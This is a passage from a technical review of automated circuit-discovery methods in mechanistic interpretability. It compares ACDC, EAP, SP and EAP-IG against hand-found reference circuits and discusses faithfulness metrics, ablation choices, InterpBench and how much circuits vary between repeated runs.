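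EAP's estimates of patching effects are poor. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* compared them with real patching effects on Docstring and found an R² of 0.27, so they explained only about a quarter of the variation. The paper concludes that EAP overestimates effects by about a factor of two. Yet EAP had a higher AUC than ACDC on two of the three language tasks. If the reference circuits contained exactly the edges that matter under patching, a rough estimate of patching should not recover them better than ACDC, which does the actual patching.

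EAP may match the reference better than ACDC partly because its search is more like the one Wang and colleagues used. EAP scores every edge in the intact model, while ACDC tests each edge in a graph that has already lost other edges. EAP also ignores the sign of an edge's effect, so it can keep edges from the Negative Name Mover Heads, which ACDC misses when it maximises the logit difference. Wang and colleagues found those heads by patching them in an otherwise intact model and looking for large changes in either direction.

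Ranking edges by their real patching effects in the intact model would help test this idea. The EAP paper did so only on Docstring, because the calculation required too much compute for GPT-2 Small. It also found that running ACDC's slower tests on the edges that EAP had kept gave better results on Docstring than EAP alone.

The ranking changes under a different standard. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to contain known circuits. During training, they swapped internal signals between prompts. Swaps inside the intended circuit had to change the output as they would in the program the circuit was meant to implement, and swaps elsewhere had to leave the output unchanged. The resulting weights look like those of an ordinary trained model, whereas most weights in a tracr model are zero.

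On 16 of these models, ACDC was clearly better than SP (p ≈ 0.0004), and plain EAP did poorly. A version of EAP that averages gradients from several points between the two signals did about as well as ACDC.

This benchmark may favour ACDC. Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients in their models were unusually small, which could make SP and plain EAP perform worse. The training used the same kind of ablation as ACDC, so the circuits are correct by design only for that ablation. With zero ablation, some components outside the circuits also affected the output. The models are tiny, and each runs a single algorithm.

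### What agreement with the reference can show

The best argument for using the hand-found circuits as a standard is that ACDC runs without them. Its objective is to stay close to the model's output with few edges, which does not directly favor the heads that people chose. The evidence for those heads also goes beyond patching. Wang and colleagues checked that the Name Mover Heads, which copy the right name to the output, attend mostly to that name. They also took the model's internal state at each name just after the first MLP layer and used the heads' weights to calculate what each head would output if it attended only to that name. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. ACDC uses neither the attention patterns nor the copying test, so its agreement about these heads is informative.

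The hand searches and ACDC are not fully independent. ACDC's authors include Conmy, who co-wrote the IOI paper, and Heimersheim, one of the two people who found the Docstring circuit. The shared method matters more. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, patching one connection after another, and ACDC automates that procedure, so both searches can miss anything that patching fails to detect.

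Some of the standard's faults could also favour SP and HISP over ACDC. For those two methods, the evaluation counts every edge between the selected components as part of the circuit. Conmy and colleagues built the IOI reference in a similar way, by joining whole groups of heads. ACDC can drop individual edges within those groups, and the evaluation counts each dropped edge as a miss.

An edge that both ACDC and the original researchers selected is therefore a good candidate for a real part of the mechanism. Where they disagree, we cannot tell from the comparison alone which is wrong. So the small circuits with no false positives are more persuasive than the AUCs, which also depend on how the test treats hundreds of disputed edges. With the KL divergence and corrupted inputs, ACDC's leads over SP on the language tasks are all below 0.05, which is too small to be strong evidence when about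 half of one reference circuit may be unnecessary.

Models with built-in circuits avoid much of this uncertainty, as long as the algorithm and the reference use the same ablation. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) still uses InterpBench tasks to evaluate ACDC. But an automated method would be most useful for behaviours that nobody has yet explained, and neither kind of reference exists for those.

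## Can a circuit be judged without a reference circuit?

Conmy and colleagues also ran a test that needs no reference circuit, using the induction task and its two-layer model, which has only 305 edges. They ran ACDC, SP and HISP at many settings on web text, then measured each circuit's KL divergence from the full model on held-out text, counting only the tokens that completed a repeated pair. A good method should reach a low divergence with few edges.

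ACDC did best both with corrupted inputs and with zeros, but its lead was small even when it used the head order that had improved its results. With zeros, every point on the Pareto frontier above 20 edges came from an ACDC run, which Conmy and colleagues call a slight advantage.

A search through hundreds of edges might find a combination that matches the output by chance. To check for this, Conmy and colleagues made "reset networks" by shuffling the weights inside each layer, which destroys the behaviour but keeps the typical size of the internal signals about the same. They then ran each method on the shuffled network to find a circuit that matched the original network's output. If a method succeeds, the circuits it finds elsewhere may also match by chance, because the shuffled network has no mechanism to find.

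All three methods reached a much lower divergence on the trained network than on the shuffled one. But SP and HISP also made progress on the shuffled network with zero ablation, and SP made some with corrupted inputs. Conmy and colleagues conclude that these two methods are somewhat more prone than ACDC to finding circuits that do not exist. A method that searched badly everywhere would also pass this test, but that does not explain ACDC's result, because ACDC also did best on the trained network. The test checks only the search method and cannot show that a particular circuit has the right edges.

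### Faithfulness

The induction test measures faithfulness, which is how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's output when everything outside it is ablated. KL divergence is one way to measure it. For IOI, researchers often use the share of the logit difference that the circuit recovers:

faithfulness = (circuit's logit difference ÷ full model's logit difference) × 100%

A score of 100% means the circuit favours the right name as strongly as the model does. A score above 100% means it favours the right name more strongly, and a negative score means it favours the wrong one.

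Faithfulness can be measured for behaviours that nobody has traced by hand, and a method's score does not fall if it chooses different edges that work equally well. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) credits Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) with arguing that overlap alone is not enough to compare circuits, and that researchers should compare the circuits' faithfulness instead. For example, ACDC's 34-edge Docstring circuit closely resembled the reference circuit but did the task badly.

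### How the IOI score depends on the test

Wang and colleagues reported that their IOI circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit in several other ways and got scores ranging from below 0% to above 100%. They varied three things:

- **Nodes or edges.** Ablating individual edges instead of whole heads gave substantially higher scores.
- **Mean or resample ablation.** Resampling gave lower scores than averages did, although the difference was statistically significant only for whole heads.
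- **Token positions.** Ignoring positions, as ACDC does, lowered the scores.

Some of these choices have a right answer. Miller and colleagues argue that a circuit defined by edges should be tested by ablating edges, and one defined at particular positions should be tested at those positions. The IOI circuit is defined in both ways, so the test that best fits the hypothesis ablates edges at specific positions. That test gives a median score well over 100%, which is a worse match to the model than the published figure.

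The score also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the percentage is taken. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all the prompts and then took the percentage. Taking a percentage for each prompt and averaging those gave substantially higher scores. For example, if the model's logit differences on two prompts were 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's were 3 and 1, the averages would be 2.25 and 2, so the circuit would recover 89%. The separate percentages would be 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%.

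Averages also hide large differences between prompts. Scores for the middle half of the IOI prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers scored in the tens of thousands of percent. Dividing by a logit difference close to zero would produce such outliers. KL divergence avoids the division, but it still depends on the ablation, as the disputed edge in the tracr model showed.

A faithfulness score describes a circuit under one kind of ablation. A low divergence under the ablation ACDC used to find its circuit shows that the search worked, but it is weaker evidence that the circuit would also have a low divergence under another.

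### Does a better score mean a better circuit?

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* tested whether the more faithful of two circuits of the same size is also the better one. Geng and colleagues ran four methods 30 times each on 14 tasks. The methods were ACDC, EAP, Edge-SP (the edge-level version of SP) and EAP-IG (the version of EAP that averages several gradients). Four of the tasks use pretrained language models: IOI, Greater-Than, Docstring and acronym completion. The other ten come from InterpBench.

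They scored every circuit by KL divergence on one set of prompts. On a second set, they measured how often the circuit's top answer matched the full model's. For Greater-Than, they instead measured how often the circuit gave a valid year. They counted a pair of circuits as misranked if the one with the better KL score did worse on the second set. The table gives the results for the pretrained models with resample ablation, and each method's average agreement with the model on IOI.

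| Method | Misranked pairs | Average loss in those pairs | Agreement on IOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.82 points | 90.5% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.10 points | 98.1% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 points | 94.7% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 1.96 points | 85.6% |

The losses are much less alarming than the misranking rates. The second set has 100 prompts, each run with three corrupted prompts, so on a task with one answer per prompt, ACDC's average loss of 0.87 points is fewer than three answers out of 300. The study counted a pair as misranked however small the gap between the two circuits, so many of these pairs may be near-ties that another sample of prompts would reverse. On the pretrained models, KL divergence, logit difference and probability difference all ranked the worse circuit higher in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons, but the loss reached five points in only 144 of those 1,354.

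The standard of comparison is also a problem, because Geng and colleagues measured behaviour on the second set under resample ablation too. They argue that ablation distorts the circuit's surroundings by giving the remaining components inputs that they would not get in the intact model, and the same distortion could affect both measurements. The clearest difference between the measurements is that KL divergence compares all the probabilities, while agreement counts only the top answer. A circuit can be closer to the model overall and still give a different top answer when the leading probabilities are close, and it isn't obvious that the circuit with more matching answers is the better explanation. Geng and colleagues concede that a circuit can match the outputs without recovering the mechanism.

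Failures were larger with other ablations. When Geng and colleagues randomly swapped edges in the Greater-Than reference circuit and scored the results with zero ablation, KL divergence misranked 53% of pairs, with an average loss of 25.5 points. But this compares a score under zero ablation with behaviour under resampling, and Miller and colleagues' results give good reason to expect the two to differ.

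The best evidence for distortion comes from a second experiment. Geng and colleagues selected 100 pairs that KL divergence had misranked on both sets of prompts, with a loss of at least half a point. They then restored some of the ablated signals to their values in the intact model, without changing either circuit. In 96 cases, they found a set of signals that corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the available groups of connections was enough.

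This shows that the ablated surroundings can determine which circuit scores better. It is weaker evidence that the original ranking was wrong, because the search could try up to 50 random sets of signals for each pair, and the restored signals can supply information that the circuit does not compute. It would help to know how often the same search reverses correct rankings.

### When overlap and faithfulness disagree

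*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) measured both overlap and faithfulness on IOI in GPT-2 Small. Its toolkit, CircuitKIT, scores whole heads and MLPs instead of edges. The table shows four of the six methods compared. EAP-GP is another variant of EAP, and CD-T splits each signal into relevant and irrelevant parts and follows both through the model. Recall is the share of 15 known IOI heads that appear among a method's 15 highest-ranked components.

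| Method | Faithfulness, corrupted inputs | Faithfulness, zero ablation | Recall of known heads | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.000 | 0.883 | 0.600 | 66 s |
| EAP-GP | 1.000 | 0.217 | 0.667 | 140 s |
| CD-T | 0.894 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 25 s |
| ACDC | 0.208 | 0.039 | 0.133 | 3,322 s |

CD-T has a perfect score under zero ablation but no overlap with the known heads, while EAP-GP has the highest overlap but a low score under zero ablation. A researcher who used only one of these measures could easily choose a method that does badly on the other.

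The contrast for CD-T is less extreme than it looks, though. Twelve of its top 15 components are MLPs, which cannot count towards the recall of heads. The faithfulness scores also appear to come from much larger circuits, because the same sparsity setting keeps about 70% of the components in the paper's other experiments. CD-T's full circuit could therefore include many of the known heads even though its top 15 components do not.

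ACDC did badly by every measure. It found two of the 15 heads (a recall of 0.133), and a random choice of 15 components would find between one and two on average. This is hard to reconcile with the original ACDC run on IOI, in which all nine heads ACDC returned belonged to the circuit found by hand. Seth and colleagues blame the conversion, because ACDC returns a set of edges of any size and they had to turn it into a ranking of components and keep a fixed number. ACDC's top 15 contained every head in layer 10, which also looks more like a product of the conversion than a plausible circuit. The comparison used one random seed, so it is weak evidence of how ACDC performs when researchers use the edges it returns.

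### Different circuits for the same task

Bayat Makou and colleagues used ACDC on a task with no reference circuit. They gave five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, sequences of random words that end by repeating the first five. The model has to continue with the word that followed those five the first time. They varied how common the words were and drew three sets of prompts for each condition, which gave 75 circuits.

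Without a reference, they had to choose the threshold τ from circuit size and KL divergence alone. For each model, they tried 11 values and picked one on the Pareto frontier of the two measures. The circuits passed several checks. Each was more accurate than 100 random circuits of the same size, and removing a circuit from the model reduced accuracy to zero or nearly zero.

But repeated runs gave different circuits. In the largest model, only 21–27% of edges appeared in all three circuits for the same condition. These circuits were still about as accurate on one another's prompts as on their own, with a ratio between 99.0% and 101.7%.

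This is a serious problem for any test based on overlap. In the largest model, pairs of circuits from the same condition had an average Jaccard similarity (shared edges divided by all the edges in either circuit) of 0.385. If two such circuits are the same size, each contains about 56% of the other's edges. A researcher who used one as the reference would conclude that the other missed about 44% of the mechanism, even though it performs just as well.

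It is also a problem for anyone who treats a single ACDC circuit as the mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest running ACDC several times and keeping the edges that most runs select. In the four larger models, the edges that appeared in at least three of the five word-frequency conditions were enough to recover nearly all of the full circuit's accuracy. The result may be weaker for behaviours with fewer alternative routes through the model, but a smaller study of subject–verb agreement found the same pattern.

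The same paper shows how much a more lenient test can raise a circuit's score. The researchers tested the edges common to all five conditions in two ways. One test kept only those edges, and the other kept every outgoing edge of any component that had at least one of them. In the largest model, accuracy was 85 percentage points higher on the second test. Miller and colleagues found the opposite on IOI, where testing whole heads gave lower scores than testing edges, so no simple correction can convert one kind of score into the other.

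### Shared benchmarks

With InterpBench, researchers can compare a circuit's output with that of a mechanism built into the model. In Geng and colleagues' experiment, ACDC's circuits agreed with the full model on 96.6% to 99.4% of answers across the ten InterpBench tasks. ACDC's average was higher than EAP's on seven tasks and Edge-SP's on four, but lower than EAP-IG's on all ten.

EAP-IG's circuits also matched the model better than the built-in circuit did on nine of the tasks, and equally well on the tenth. All the circuits for a task had the same number of edges, so EAP-IG's advantage didn't come from keeping more of the model. If a circuit that researchers deliberately trained into a model can match its output less closely than another circuit does, a high score can't establish that a method has found the mechanism. The edge budgets were also generous, because Geng and colleagues had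 to expand the built-in circuits from between 9 and 30 edges to between 72 and 587 to run them as sets of edges, and every method could use the larger number.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues introduced in 2025, scores circuit-discovery methods on a common set of tasks. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that a variant of EAP-IG has the best average score on MIB. But on their own copying task, ACDC did far better than EAP-IG with the same number of edges. In the four larger models, ACDC's circuits gave the right answer 88–96% of the time, while EAP-IG's did so 2–15% of the time.

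Part of this disagreement may come from how researchers turn EAP-IG's scores into a circuit. Keeping the highest-scoring edges, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did, can leave disconnected pieces. ACDC's search is less likely to keep an edge that has no path to the output. The methods that replaced ACDC are much faster and often better, but the ranking of methods varies across tasks.

### Checking a circuit in the intact model

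All these scores depend on ablation, but a researcher can also check a circuit's predictions in an unaltered model. Conmy and colleagues describe an example by Mathwin and colleagues (2023), who used ACDC to study how GPT-2 Small chooses a pronoun, a behaviour nobody had traced before. Given "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't", the model should continue with "he".

ACDC returned a circuit in which two heads in the middle layers read the name and pass information to the position of "is", where two later heads read it. If the circuit is right, the middle heads should attend to the name and the later heads to "is". Mathwin and colleagues ran the model normally and found both patterns. ACDC had not used attention patterns to choose these heads, so the match is separate evidence for the route. It cannot show that the circuit is complete, because the check covers only the heads ACDC returned.
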